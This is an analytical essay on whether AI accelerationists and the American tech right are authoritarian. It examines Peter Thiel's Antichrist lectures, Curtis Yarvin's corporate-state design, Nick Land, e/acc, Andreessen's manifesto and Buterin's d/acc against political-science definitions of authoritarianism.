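# Are Accelerationism and the Tech Right Authoritarian? The Charge and the Evidence

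## The two accusations and what "authoritarian" means

In the debate over how to govern artificial intelligence (AI), each side now accuses the other of authoritarianism. Accelerationists hold that technology, especially AI, should advance as fast as possible and that slowing it does harm. AI safety advocates want limits on advanced AI because they expect it to pose severe risks, which some say include human extinction. Many opponents of regulation warn that such limits lead to a controlling state, perhaps a global one. Safety advocates and critics on the left reply that those who give this warning have authoritarian ideas, allies and business plans themselves. Much of the dispute arises because the two sides rarely mean the same thing by "authoritarian".

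### The charge against regulation

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has given the best-known version of the warning. In September and October 2025, Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the false saviour who in Christian tradition takes over the world before its end. Recordings soon reached journalists. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reports that Thiel told the audience that people who want limits on technology would open the way to worldwide totalitarian rule.

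Thiel described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* in Reason, a sympathetic libertarian magazine. His "legionnaires of the Antichrist" included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Such people, Thiel said, "argue for world government to stop science". Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky, as Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* pointed out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, summarises a later essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in which AI safety researchers unintentionally help build the treaties and regulators that a future tyrant would need.

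Without the scripture, the argument runs roughly as follows. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered disease and perhaps AI, cross borders. A ban that one country keeps and another ignores protects nobody, so anyone who takes these dangers seriously has reason to want controls on every country and an authority strong enough to enforce them. Fear makes the public willing to grant that authority its powers. Once it exists, nobody can move out of its reach, and no rival state remains to shelter dissenters or show that people could live differently. Thiel has added in interviews that people in a society without growth fight over shares of a fixed total, and that such fights favour autocrats.

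Some people worried about catastrophic technology really have proposed world government. Thiel and Wolfe's *Voyages to the End of the World*, in First Things, cites a 1946 film that called for worldwide control of atomic energy as a matter of life or death, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who agreed that there could be no lasting peace without world government. In 2019, Bostrom published a paper on whether humanity could survive some inventions without much stronger global governance and surveillance. Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel, defends the lectures in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. He quotes Thiel calling one-world governance the "default political solution" to existential risks, and warns against trying to protect freedom by surrendering it to a global sovereign.

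Reason reads the lectures as mostly libertarian and likens them to Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the American government grew through emergencies. Thiel complained of tax treaties, sanctions and a payments system that lets governments watch money everywhere, and saw them as the beginnings of a system nobody can escape. In the lectures, the United States is both the country most likely to restrain a world state and the one most likely to become its seat. Thiel's concerns extend to the American right. He considers Vice President JD Vance "too close to the Pope" because he fears a fusion of church and state.

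The argument is strong against a permanent worldwide halt to AI with intrusive enforcement. It is much weaker against a law that makes a company publish its safety tests or lets an injured user sue, since neither needs a world authority. To condemn those laws as well, Thiel has to argue that small rules lead to a world state. The examples he gave the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat were the American drug and nuclear regulators. Other countries tend to copy these regulators' judgments, but that influence is not evidence of a world government.

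Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who would regulate Thiel. This is grounds for suspicion, though a self-interested man can still be right. Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss any particular regulation in good faith. Parts of the lectures are also hard to reconcile with a warning against unaccountable power. Reason notes that Thiel praised the CIA of the 1960s to the 1980s as a "rogue thing" outside the State Department, and looked back fondly on an anti-communism that permitted "some pretty bad stuff". *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, from The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel, includes extracts in which he concedes that companies like PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted" by the system he fears.

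Thiel has kept up the campaign. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he told closed audiences in Nashville in September and October 2026 that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, had "brainwashed" a significant portion of the people working on AI.

### The counter-charge

The reply to Thiel and like-minded technologists contains four separate claims, which writers tend to run together.

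One accusation is that some leading technologists have absorbed the ideas of neoreaction, the anti-democratic school of the blogger Curtis Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land, which advocates running the state like a company. Barrett (2026) writes in *Thinking About the ‘Tech Fascists’ and What to Do About Them*, a review of two books, that Thiel drew ideas from Yarvin and promoted him.

Another concerns private jurisdictions, where founders and investors would write the law. In *The Nerd Reich*, one of the books Barrett reviews, the journalist Gil Durán describes Thiel's wish to escape politics for the internet, outer space or self-governing communities floating at sea. Astra Taylor and Naomi Klein discuss schemes for privately governed cities in their book *End Times Fascism*.

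The accusation also concerns political alliances. Taylor, speaking to Desikan in *Astra Taylor on Big Tech, Fascism and Reclaiming Democratic Power* (2026), describes a coalition of religious believers in the end times, ethnic nationalists and "tech accelerationist end timers", allied with the Trump administration. Barrett reports that Elon Musk spent at least $291 million supporting Donald Trump and other Republican candidates in 2024, and that Thiel bankrolled Vance's career. But funding the campaign of someone who then wins a free election is ordinary politics, however large the sum. The strength of the accusation depends on what the ally does in office and how much the donor helps.

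The last claim is that if governments leave AI and its infrastructure alone, a few companies may gain power that nobody voted for and nobody can check, whatever their intentions. In *Muskism*, the other book Barrett reviews, Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff argue that Musk offers states and individuals self-reliance on condition that they connect to his own systems. The Pentagon and NASA increasingly depend on the rocket company SpaceX, and soldiers increasingly rely on its Starlink satellites. Taylor says corporations were the junior partner in the fascism of the 1920s and 1930s, whereas today's corporations treat the state as something to exploit for contracts and legal protection.

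These claims can conflict. Taylor thinks technologists sided with Trump because of money, above all the promised profits of the AI boom, and dismisses Yarvin's proposals as "banalities". If Taylor is right, neoreactionary ideas had little to do with that choice, and the critics who write mostly about Yarvin are focusing on the wrong cause.

The book-length versions of the charge come from left critics, who object to the technology industry mainly for its concentrated wealth and power. Taylor, Klein, Slobodian and Tarnoff are in this group, and Durán, a former adviser to Democratic politicians, is close to it. Their complaint does not depend on AI posing a risk of catastrophe. Mike Brock, a former executive at the payments company Block, reaches a similar conclusion from liberal premises. In Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, he argues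 that accelerationists treat technical progress as a fate people must submit to, and that calling doubters "decels" shuts down debate. The first point is serious, but the second seems exaggerated, because people can still answer an insult. Brock also moves too quickly to "fascism", since a person can want very little regulation and still accept that voters decide how much there will be.

Safety advocates are harder to place. Charlie Angus, a former Canadian member of parliament, comes close to joining the two traditions. His *Peter Thiel Meets the Antichrist* (2026) opens with the 2023 statement in which AI experts called preventing extinction a global priority, then turns to the men from Thiel's circle who entered the Trump administration. But Angus is a left-wing politician who shares the safety advocates' fear, not a specialist. Among specialists, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose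 Hadshar of the research group Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which describes how a small group, including company leaders, could use AI to seize power. It supports the claim about private power but does not accuse any movement of wanting such a coup. Yudkowsky's published answer to the lectures did not return the accusation either. The Nerd Reich quotes him as saying that authorities from several Christian denominations reject Thiel's theology.

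### Accelerationists and the tech right

Most versions of the counter-charge treat accelerationists and right-wing technologists as one group, but the two only partly overlap.

The form of accelerationism that matters for AI is effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement for fast, unrestricted AI progress. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos", and others began it in 2022. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took up the cause and wrote "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Brock treats as the movement's clearest political statement. Accelerationists are united by their view of how fast AI should progress, while the tech right is a loose group of technology investors, founders and writers who support the American right. Andreessen belongs to both, and Taylor points to his posts as an influence on federal AI policy under Trump.

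A leading figure of the tech right can support slowing AI down, as Musk did. He was the largest Republican donor of 2024, but in September 2026 he publicly backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for the industry to deliberately slow the pace at which models gain new abilities, Tuddenham reports. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed it too. Thiel also fits accelerationism only partly. He fiercely opposes AI regulation, but he told Douthat that AI is probably about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s, a modest estimate compared with the cosmic hopes of e/acc.

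A critic who calls both accelerationists and the tech right authoritarian needs separate evidence for each group. Musk's donations are weak evidence about a software engineer with an e/acc badge on a profile page, and an e/acc manifesto is weak evidence about how Palantir treats the people in its clients' databases.

### Regimes, practices and private government

Political scientists long reserved "authoritarian" for states. The standard definition comes from Juan Linz, who in 1964 was trying to describe Franco's Spain, a country neither democratic nor totalitarian. As Linz and Stepan, in *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, restate it, an authoritarian regime has four marks:

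- It permits some political pluralism, but of a limited kind that is "not responsible".
- It has a characteristic mentality in place of an elaborate guiding ideology.
- For most of its life it does not try to mobilise the population.
- A leader or small group rules within limits that are "formally ill-defined" but in practice fairly predictable.

A totalitarian regime differs from an authoritarian one on every count. It wipes out nearly all independent political, economic and social life, follows a utopian ideology, drives people into mass organisations and places no known limits on its rulers.

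By these definitions, the world state Thiel fears, which preaches peace and safety and tolerates nothing outside itself, would be closer to the totalitarian type. The critics fear a city or country run by a chief executive, with a lively private economy and no elections, which would be closer to the authoritarian type. But the definition of authoritarianism cannot settle the dispute, because it classifies regimes, not investors or campaign groups. It is also very broad. Using ratings for 1978 to 1987, Linz and Stepan calculated that the old division into democratic, authoritarian and totalitarian regimes would class 116 of 125 nondemocratic countries as authoritarian, so they proposed two further types.

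Psychologists use the word differently again, to describe people who want order and hierarchy and fear outsiders. A common measure, which Marlies Glasius describes in *What authoritarianism is ... and is not* (2018), records whether people value obedience and good manners in a child above independence and curiosity. An investor who prizes independence and curiosity would presumably score low, whatever political order they hoped to build.

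Glasius, a scholar of international relations at the University of Amsterdam, finds three faults in the definitions based on regimes. They describe what authoritarianism lacks rather than what it is, rely too heavily on elections, and limit authoritarianism to national states. *Taking off the blinkers* (Glasius 2018) proposes looking at practices instead. It defines an authoritarian practice as a pattern of actions in an organised setting that sabotages accountability to the people over whom a political actor has control, or to their representatives, "by disabling their access to information and/or disabling their voice".

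The word "pattern" in that definition excludes single lies. Glasius does not count Trump's boast about the size of the 2017 inauguration crowd, but does count the allegation of millions of illegal votes, which Trump and several officials repeated and then made the subject of an official investigation. Hungary's 2010 media law illustrates the disabling of voice, because it let a government-controlled board impose ruinous fines on broadcasters without formally censoring anyone. Glasius also separates authoritarian practices from illiberal ones, which violate a person's autonomy or dignity. The CIA's secret detention programme of 2002 to 2008 was plainly illiberal. It also raised the question of authoritarianism, because an elected president's administration hid it even from members of the congressional intelligence committees.

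This definition suits the dispute much better than Linz's, since it can apply to an elected government, an agency or a partnership between a state and a company. It also keeps the word from being applied loosely to the accused. Lobbying against a bill is not sabotage by itself. Hiding facts that legislators need to judge the bill would be sabotage if it became a habit and the people doing it held power over those the bill was meant to protect.

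The phrase "political actor" leaves out businesses, however, and much of the counter-charge is about them. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with penalties, so a workplace has a government just as a country does. A government is private when those in charge can treat their decisions as none of their subordinates' business. Anderson's main example is the American employer, who can often dismiss workers without giving a reason, and sometimes for what they do or say in their own time. Anderson argues that workers' freedom to quit does not make this power any less dictatorial, since Italians could emigrate under Mussolini and he was still a dictator.

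Defenders of markets can fairly object that the comparison goes too far. Changing jobs is usually much easier than changing countries, and competition for staff restrains employers, while Mussolini faced no comparable restraint. We should therefore measure how hard it is for people to leave. A company's rule over people is mild when they have good alternatives, even if they have no vote in it, but its power starts to resemble a state's when they have none.

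### Doctrine, conduct and effect

Three tests follow from these definitions. The test of doctrine, from Linz, is whether a movement argues for a political order whose rulers answer to nobody beneath them. The test of conduct, from Glasius, is whether the movement's people act, repeatedly and in an organised way, to keep those under their power uninformed or unheard. The test of effect, from Anderson, is whether the movement's policies would leave people under a power they can neither contest nor easily leave, regardless of who holds it or what anyone intended.

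A movement can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a circle of bloggers wants to replace elections with a chief executive who answers only to shareholders, but they hold no office, hide no records and silence nobody. They fail on doctrine and pass on conduct. Now suppose a company whose founders admire the bloggers' essays comes to run the only payment network in a town, and cuts people off without explanation or appeal. The company fails on effect, and would fail just as badly if its founders had never read the essays and often praised democracy.

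Thiel's charge against the safety advocates is mainly about effect, since in his account these "legionnaires" do not know what they are building. Most of the critics' best-known material, on Yarvin and the Antichrist, concerns doctrine. Alliances matter to the test of conduct only to the extent that the allies help disable accountability. Private cities raise questions of doctrine, conduct and effect, because they have founding texts, managers and residents. The critics' claim about unchecked private power is also about effect, and here the two accusations are most alike. Both are largely forecasts, Thiel's about a world authority and the critics' about a handful of companies, so anyone who demands evidence for one should demand it for the other.

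## What neoreactionary and accelerationist writings say

Curtis Yarvin, the American programmer who founded neoreaction under the pen name Mencius Moldbug, describes his own philosophy of government as "anti-democratic, and frankly authoritarian" in *Patchwork* (2008), a series of blog posts reprinted in Cave Complex's anthology *Patchwork, A Reader*. That description is explicit enough to apply the test of doctrine without interpretation. It is harder to say whether his design contains safeguards that would make the label misleading, and whether the accelerationists who began posting in 2022 argue for anything similar.

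### The state as a company

Yarvin opened his blog in April 2007 with "A Formalist Manifesto", which treats violence as an engineering problem rather than a moral one, according to emptywheel's *Introduction to Yarvin's Formalism* (2025). He argues that people fight when they want the same thing and cannot tell who would win it. He thinks neither pacifism nor social justice solves this, the latter because nobody knows how to divide things equally or keep them equal. His remedy is to work out who controls what today, record it as property, and stop asking whether the owners deserve it. For the United States, that would mean treating the government as a corporation and issuing shares to people in proportion to the power they already hold.

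Yarvin calls the resulting form of state neocameralism, a name that recalls cameralism, the science of administration in eighteenth-century Prussia and other German states. In *Patchwork* he imagines a world of tens or hundreds of thousands of tiny sovereign countries, each owned by a company that ignores its residents' opinions. His design is "all 'exit,' no 'voice,'" where "exit" is the economist Albert Hirschman's term for leaving in response to bad rule and "voice" is his term for staying and demanding change.

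In Yarvin's proposal, anonymous shareholders own each country, which he calls a realm. He would probably forbid residents to hold shares, because they might vote for policies that benefited them at the other owners' expense. The shareholders appoint a chief executive, called the Delegate, whom a majority can dismiss at any time for any reason. An early version allowed for a board of directors between the shareholders and the Delegate, but Yarvin removed it because he saw it as one more place where things could go wrong. Until dismissed, the Delegate has what Yarvin calls "total power", with no separate legislature or court.

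Yarvin proposes cryptographic control of weapons because an executive, or Delegate, who commands an army might refuse to go. The shareholders jointly control a master key, and the Delegate needs fresh authorisation from it at regular intervals. Authority then passes down through the officers to individual weapons, which will not fire without a valid code. If the Delegate rebels, the shareholders authorise a successor, and only the loyal soldiers have working guns. Yarvin expects this to take a few days and to end with the old Delegate's execution.

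The hard part is building an army around such a key, since the mathematics for sharing it already exists. Adi Shamir and George Blakley separately invented secret sharing in 1979. Suppose any 51 of 100 shareholders should be able to unlock the key. In Shamir's method, a dealer hides the key as the point where a random polynomial curve of degree 50 crosses the vertical axis, and gives each shareholder a different point on the curve. Any 51 of these points determine the curve and so reveal the key. Fifty points are compatible with every possible key, so fifty shareholders together learn nothing about it.

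Residents sign a contract with the realm, but only the realm can enforce it. They can appeal any dispute up to the Delegate, who may interpret the contract or suspend it. The realm takes everyone's DNA and iris scans, tracks all travel and fills the city with cameras. Yarvin concedes that most people would call this Orwellian. He claims that residents get one great freedom in exchange, the freedom to think what they like, because a ruler who does not depend on public support has no reason to care what people think and no need for propaganda.

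Yarvin relies on the freedom to leave to restrain all this power. Every contract would probably include the right to depart with one's property for any realm willing to take the emigrant. A realm earns its money from the value of its land, which falls if people flee or are afraid to come. Yarvin admits that a realm could revoke this right and enslave its population, but he thinks that would be bad business, and points to the difference in land values between North and South Korea.

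He also argues from history that terror comes from insecure power. Stalin, he says, murdered because any senior Bolshevik could have replaced him, while a hereditary king with a clear line of succession had less to fear and so killed less. On this view, a ruler whom no resident could overthrow would have no motive for terror.

Yarvin's design fails the test of doctrine because nobody beneath the Delegate has any means of correcting him. The Delegate does answer to absentee owners, which separates the scheme from a plain dictatorship. In Glasius's terms, Yarvin would make disabling the residents' voice a founding principle.

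### Where the design breaks

The right of exit depends on another realm being willing to admit the person who leaves. Yarvin recognizes this problem when he imagines a company, Friscorp, taking over San Francisco, demolishing the slums and admitting only people who are harmless and can afford to live there. The slums' inhabitants may have nowhere to go, because other realms are also businesses and have no reason to accept people who cost more than they bring in. In *Patchwork*, Yarvin jokes about turning them into fuel for the city's buses, then offers what he calls a humane alternative to genocide, which is permanent solitary confinement in sealed cells with access to a virtual-reality world. He expects this to be rare, because charities or individuals could take on unwanted people as dependants and give them orders, as a parent does a child.

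The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made this the centre of his attack on the scheme in *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013). He quotes a post in which Yarvin calls it the "dire problem" and calculates, with deliberate brutality, that shooting California's unproductive citizens would raise the state's market value. Yarvin's answer to the problem is that a government of law does not commit mass murder, that it would have promised to protect its subjects, that its reputation would suffer, and that the king would be serving God's will. Alexander responds that a government which makes the law can also change it. A promise made on taking office restrains a ruler only if he needs the people's consent, and the scheme exists to remove that need.

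Yarvin also suggests that the king could create work for the unskilled, for instance by paving roads with brick instead of asphalt. Alexander finds it odd that a chief executive hired to maximise profit would damage his own economy for the sake of dignity. This objection seems decisive. Yarvin rejects moral responsibility in government because he thinks no structure can enforce it, and offers financial responsibility as a workable substitute. Yet he asks the ruler to act morally when financial responsibility would lead to something monstrous.

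Yarvin gives a more serious answer in the third part of *Patchwork*, where he proposes converting public spending on good causes into shares. The National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency, then had a budget of about $30 billion a year. It would receive securities paying the same amount and would never have to lobby Congress again. This might keep good causes funded, but the poor would have no claim on anyone and could only hope that a charity with shares would help them. And if charities hold votes as well as dividends, they may vote for things other than profit, which would bring back the arguments over purpose that Yarvin designed the company to avoid.

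Leaving is also hard for people whom other countries would welcome. Alexander observes that Americans can already move freely among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons. They stay because of friends, family, jobs and property. He thinks the people most able to leave are refugees with nothing to lose and the very rich, whose money is often abroad already.

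A defender of exit could fairly reply that a shop may improve its service after only a few customers leave, if losing them hurts the business. By the same logic, the threat of exit protects the residents whose departure would hurt a realm's income. A realm would work hard to keep a software firm and its engineers, but it could treat a tenant with a sick parent and no savings much worse before its income suffered.

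Alexander also asks what would happen if someone cut the army's weapons off from the network. If the guns work without a signal, plotters could jam it and continue their coup, but if they lock without one, a foreign army could jam it and invade. And the locks would not stop guerrillas who had their own weapons. Even anomalyuk (2016), who took neocameralism seriously, concluded in *Checked Power* that shareholders could not enforce their votes on a sovereign company without the locks.

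Even if the locks worked perfectly, they would protect the shareholders from the Delegate and the Delegate from the soldiers, but not residents from the shareholders. They would also remove the one check that has sometimes saved people under tyranny, soldiers' ability to change sides or refuse to fire on a crowd.

How the state would govern therefore depends on what its owners want. Alexander doubts that they would care only about profit. If every American held a share, and banning abortion somehow earned the state $10 billion a year, each would gain about $30, and hardly any supporters of abortion rights would change their vote for that. If ten thousand people held all the shares, they would be multibillionaires, who often turn from money to causes they want to be remembered for.

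Alexander also doubts that shareholders think long-term. He says that at a discount rate of 10%, income thirty or more years away makes up only 4% of a share's price. The figure is closer to 6% if income is constant (one divided by 1.1 to the thirtieth power) and about 14% if it grows by 3% a year. Owners of a growing city would therefore have somewhat more reason to plan ahead than he allows, though still not much.

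Yarvin's history also omits the Congo Free State, which was probably the closest thing to a profit-making sovereign in modern times. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled it as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908 and faced no serious rival for his title. His agents forced villagers to collect rubber through hostage-taking, mutilation and killing on an enormous scale. This refutes the idea that a secure owner seeking revenue has no motive for terror. It is not a fair test of Yarvin's whole design, because the Congo had no competing realms next door and its people had no right to leave.

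Yarvin's general reply to all such objections is that every other system has the same flaw. He argues in *Patchwork* that no government can limit itself, because somebody always has the final decision. If a supreme court can overrule everyone, the judges are sovereign, and only their consciences restrain them. He is partly right, since a constitution cannot enforce itself. But a president who wants to jail an opponent needs prosecutors, judges, jailers and often legislators to go along. Yarvin regards the need for their cooperation as waste, but it protects the opponent because each of them can refuse.

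Alexander's critique has weaknesses outside its discussion of the corporate state. In March 2014 he added a note saying that he no longer endorsed some of its statements and that the opening section, on whether society is in decline, was the weakest. The reactionary blogger Foseti had already objected that he had never read a reactionary who thought everything was getting worse, in a reply quoted in Isegoria's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013).

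Yarvin has since moved away from the design. Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Moldbug Sold Out* quotes at length from Yarvin's early posts, which warned that right-wing populism was the road to Hitler and that a dictatorship without shareholder control would decay into rule by gangsters. Alexander drew sixteen conditions for a safe autocracy from those posts and judged that the Trump administration met none of them. Yet Yarvin now urges Trump to govern like a chief executive, arguing that companies are small monarchies and make excellent products such as laptops.

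Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that companies can do without a separation of powers because a state stands above them. If Apple's chief executive kept the shareholders' dividends for himself, the American government would stop him. Nobody stands above the American government, so its parts have to restrain one another. Alexander relies heavily on the board of directors that Yarvin once required, although Yarvin had deleted the board from *Patchwork* and let shareholders dismiss the Delegate directly. The criticism holds despite this mistake, because a president with a chief executive's powers would have neither a board nor shareholders to dismiss him. Alexander allows that Yarvin may simply believe in supporting whoever rules. Either way, Yarvin's recent position is more authoritarian than the old one, because it keeps the unlimited executive and drops the owners who could remove him.

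### Land's escape and Thiel's

Nick Land developed the ideas on Yarvin's blog into a school of thought. His long online essay "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012) gave neoreaction its other name. Land endorses the corporate state, which he calls "gov-corp", and reduces its constitution to "no voice, free exit". He is more hostile to democracy than to any particular government. He argues that voters and politicians encourage each other to consume what earlier generations saved, and that a society that cannot stop will eventually collapse.

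Land also adds two themes that the share-ownership model does not require. Much of the essay is about race, and he openly sympathizes with writers who treat racial inequality as partly biological. It ends with the prospect of humans re-engineering themselves into something new. The other theme comes from his work in the 1990s, when he taught at the University of Warwick and described capitalism and machine intelligence as one runaway process that humans serve without controlling. Yarvin wants a competent ruler to restore order, but Land is much less interested in order and sees the corporate state mainly as a way to remove whatever slows that process down.

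Early in the essay, Land quotes Peter Thiel: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." The sentence comes from "The Education of a Libertarian", which Thiel wrote in April 2009 for Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. Thiel argued that "capitalist democracy" had become a contradiction in terms because of the growing number of welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women, two groups he considered hard for libertarians to win. He wanted libertarians to give up on winning elections and instead escape politics "in all its forms" through the refuges online, in space and at sea that Durán describes.

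The remark about women caused an outcry, and Thiel added a clarification within weeks. He wrote that it would be absurd to suggest that anyone would take away women's votes or that doing so would solve anything. He did not think any class of people should lose the vote, but he had "little hope that voting will make things better".

Thiel's clarification withdrew a possible inference about women but kept his judgment that democracy threatens freedom. Critics often quote the sentence about freedom and democracy without the clarification, and defenders sometimes mistake the clarification for a retraction. Unlike Yarvin, who calls for an absolute executive, Thiel proposes no ruler and no constitution. This matters for the test of doctrine, because a person can despair of voting without wishing to rule anyone. The charge becomes stronger once people move into one of his refuges, because somebody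 has to govern a floating city, and Thiel does not explain who would choose its rulers or how residents could remove them.

### Acceleration without a throne

The founding texts of e/acc, which Verdon and several other pseudonymous writers posted online in 2022, hardly discuss constitutions and start instead from physics. The writers argue that living things capture energy and use it to spread, and that the laws of thermodynamics favour whatever does so most effectively. In their view, civilisation continues this trend, and capitalism is a kind of intelligence that directs it. Verdon and his co-author Bayeslord wrote that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. They declared no particular loyalty to biological life, so machines could carry on the work.

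Land's influence on the e/acc writers is easy to recognise. Both he and they treat technology and capital as a single process with its own direction, and both think resistance is futile. The claim that resistance is futile is the authoritarian element, if there is one. If acceleration follows from thermodynamics, voters cannot stop it, and a person who objects to a data centre or a new model seems merely confused about nature. The argument is poor. A process can tend in a bad direction, and if nobody could slow acceleration down, a movement to defend it would have no purpose.

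The e/acc writers reach political conclusions close to the opposite of Yarvin's. They distrust central control because they think no single planner can know enough, and they favour experiment, competition and variety. Verdon has argued that governments and a few licensed companies should not control AI on everyone else's behalf, and the movement strongly supports open-source models that anyone can run. These texts do not propose a figure like Yarvin's Delegate or a plan to abolish elections.

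Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", from October 2023, gives the movement a more conventional politics. It consists mostly of short declarations beginning "We believe". Andreessen first tells readers that they have been lied to about technology, which he credits with nearly all material progress. He then praises markets because sellers must improve or close when buyers leave. He writes that the motto of every monopoly and every central institution without that discipline is "We don't care, because we don't have to."

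That sentence could serve as an objection to neocameralism. Yarvin and Andreessen both rely on customers being able to go elsewhere. In Andreessen's market, the seller of a bad product loses a sale, and a court or regulator will usually stop him if he holds the customer captive. Yarvin's seller also owns the courts and the police, so customers can't rely on them to stop him.

A few lines later, Andreessen writes that technology and markets together make up what Land called the "techno-capital machine", an engine of endless growth. He calls himself an accelerationist and defines accelerationism as deliberately propelling technological development. Mike Brock's complaint that accelerationists treat progress as inevitable therefore fits Verdon better than Andreessen, who thinks people have to choose progress and may fail to.

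Andreessen comes closest to treating his cause as beyond dispute in the passage on AI. He writes that slowing AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Taken literally, this makes a legislator who votes for a safety test an accomplice to killing. He also describes techno-optimism as a material philosophy, not a political one, though he then takes positions on regulation, welfare and national power. People who see their programme as the way to save lives will have little patience with a majority that votes against it. That attitude is worrying, but it is common among campaigners of every kind, including some safety advocates.

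Andreessen then lists his enemies, including statism, authoritarianism, central planning, monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulators to their own advantage. He also attacks experts who, in his view, play God with other people's lives and suffer none of the consequences. Elsewhere he says that America and its allies should be strong, and discusses the sources of strength in liberal democracies. A neoreactionary could not have written those lines sincerely. The section on enemies also condemns "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "existential risk" as slogans of a campaign against technology, which puts people who study technology's dangers among the opponents of life.

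The manifesto closes with a list of more than fifty "patron saints". Land is on it, as are Verdon and Bayeslord under their online names, but Yarvin is not. Critics have emphasized the inclusion of Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism in 1909 and helped write the Fascist manifesto ten years later. Andreessen also adapts a passage on beauty and struggle from Marinetti's Futurist manifesto, substituting technology for poetry. These references do link Andreessen's manifesto to a writer who admired violence and became a fascist. But the list also includes Bertrand Russell, who called for world government after 1945, and the economist Brad DeLong, who served in Bill Clinton's Treasury. Since it includes both Land and Russell, the list cannot commit Andreessen to the politics of either.

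The manifesto is not authoritarian in doctrine, because Andreessen does not argue for rulers whom the ruled cannot remove. He does share Land's image of technology as a machine with its own momentum, and Yarvin's trust in customers who can leave. His weak point is the flat assertion that markets prevent monopolies. If that turned out to be false for AI, his programme could produce the concentrated power he condemns, and he offers no remedy for it. Whether it would have that effect cannot be determined from the text.

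### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to the manifesto a month later in an essay called "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology has done immense good and that delaying it does harm, but he argued that speed is not enough because some inventions help attackers and others help defenders. He proposed d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential development. Developers would deliberately favour tools such as better vaccines and air filtration, secure software, and ways of checking information that do not require a central authority to decide what is true.

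Buterin's argument for d/acc is political. He reasons that people need a strong protector when attack is easy, and protectors tend to become masters, whereas easy defence lets small communities look after themselves without anyone holding supreme power. He expects AI to upset this balance. Rulers have always needed other people to watch, police and fight for them, and those people could refuse. Automated surveillance and weapons might remove that need. Yarvin offers an army that cannot disobey as the solution to the problem of control, but Buterin considers such an army one of the worst things that could happen.

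Buterin's views also complicate Thiel's picture of the people who want limits. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin considered how to slow AI in an emergency and favoured legal liability first. If that proved too weak, large AI chips could require weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running, which would allow a worldwide cut in computing power for a year or two. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so no signatory could switch off only its rivals' chips.

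Buterin's proposal, like *Patchwork*, relies on cryptographic control of powerful machines. Yarvin gives the keys to anonymous owners who can aim the weapons at anyone, whereas Buterin would divide them among public institutions that could only stop all the machines at once. Thiel would still see the beginnings of a world authority, with some reason, because bodies with a veto over the world's computing could demand more power. Buterin considers this global brake even though he loves technology and fears concentrated power.

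### How much a text can prove

Some recent scholarship relies less on neoreaction than the popular books do. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen (2025) begins with the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state that protects people from aggression and otherwise leaves them alone. Cohen finds the same view central to debates over technology regulation, where individual liberty comes first and the danger to it comes from the state. She describes technology oligarchs as people who operate on an enormous scale without comparable accountability.

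If Cohen is right, critics can explain without invoking Yarvin how people who value freedom could end up supporting unaccountable power. Someone who looks for threats to liberty only in government will not notice them in a company. That description fits Andreessen's manifesto better than "neoreactionary" does. It is also a milder charge, because overlooking a threat is less serious than wanting to rule.

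In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres linked the race to build human-level AI to a family of futurist ideologies with roots in eugenics. They included effective altruism, and with it much of AI safety, in the same family. If such roots were enough to show that a movement is authoritarian, both sides of this dispute would be authoritarian.

Texts are good evidence of what their authors argued at a particular time. Yarvin designed a state without elections, in an argument that runs to well over a hundred printed pages. The introduction to the official archive of Moldbug's *Unqualified Reservations* warns readers not to take everything literally. That warning seems right for the biodiesel passage, but it would be strange to apply it to rule by shareholders, which Yarvin explains patiently and defends against objections.

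The archive's editors removed the original readers' comments at Yarvin's request. According to a comment on the Substack newsletter vincentl3, early readers, including the computer scientist Nick Szabo, had objected that a sovereign's rulers would face different incentives from a company's managers. People who read only the official version can't see how early Yarvin's own audience found this central flaw.

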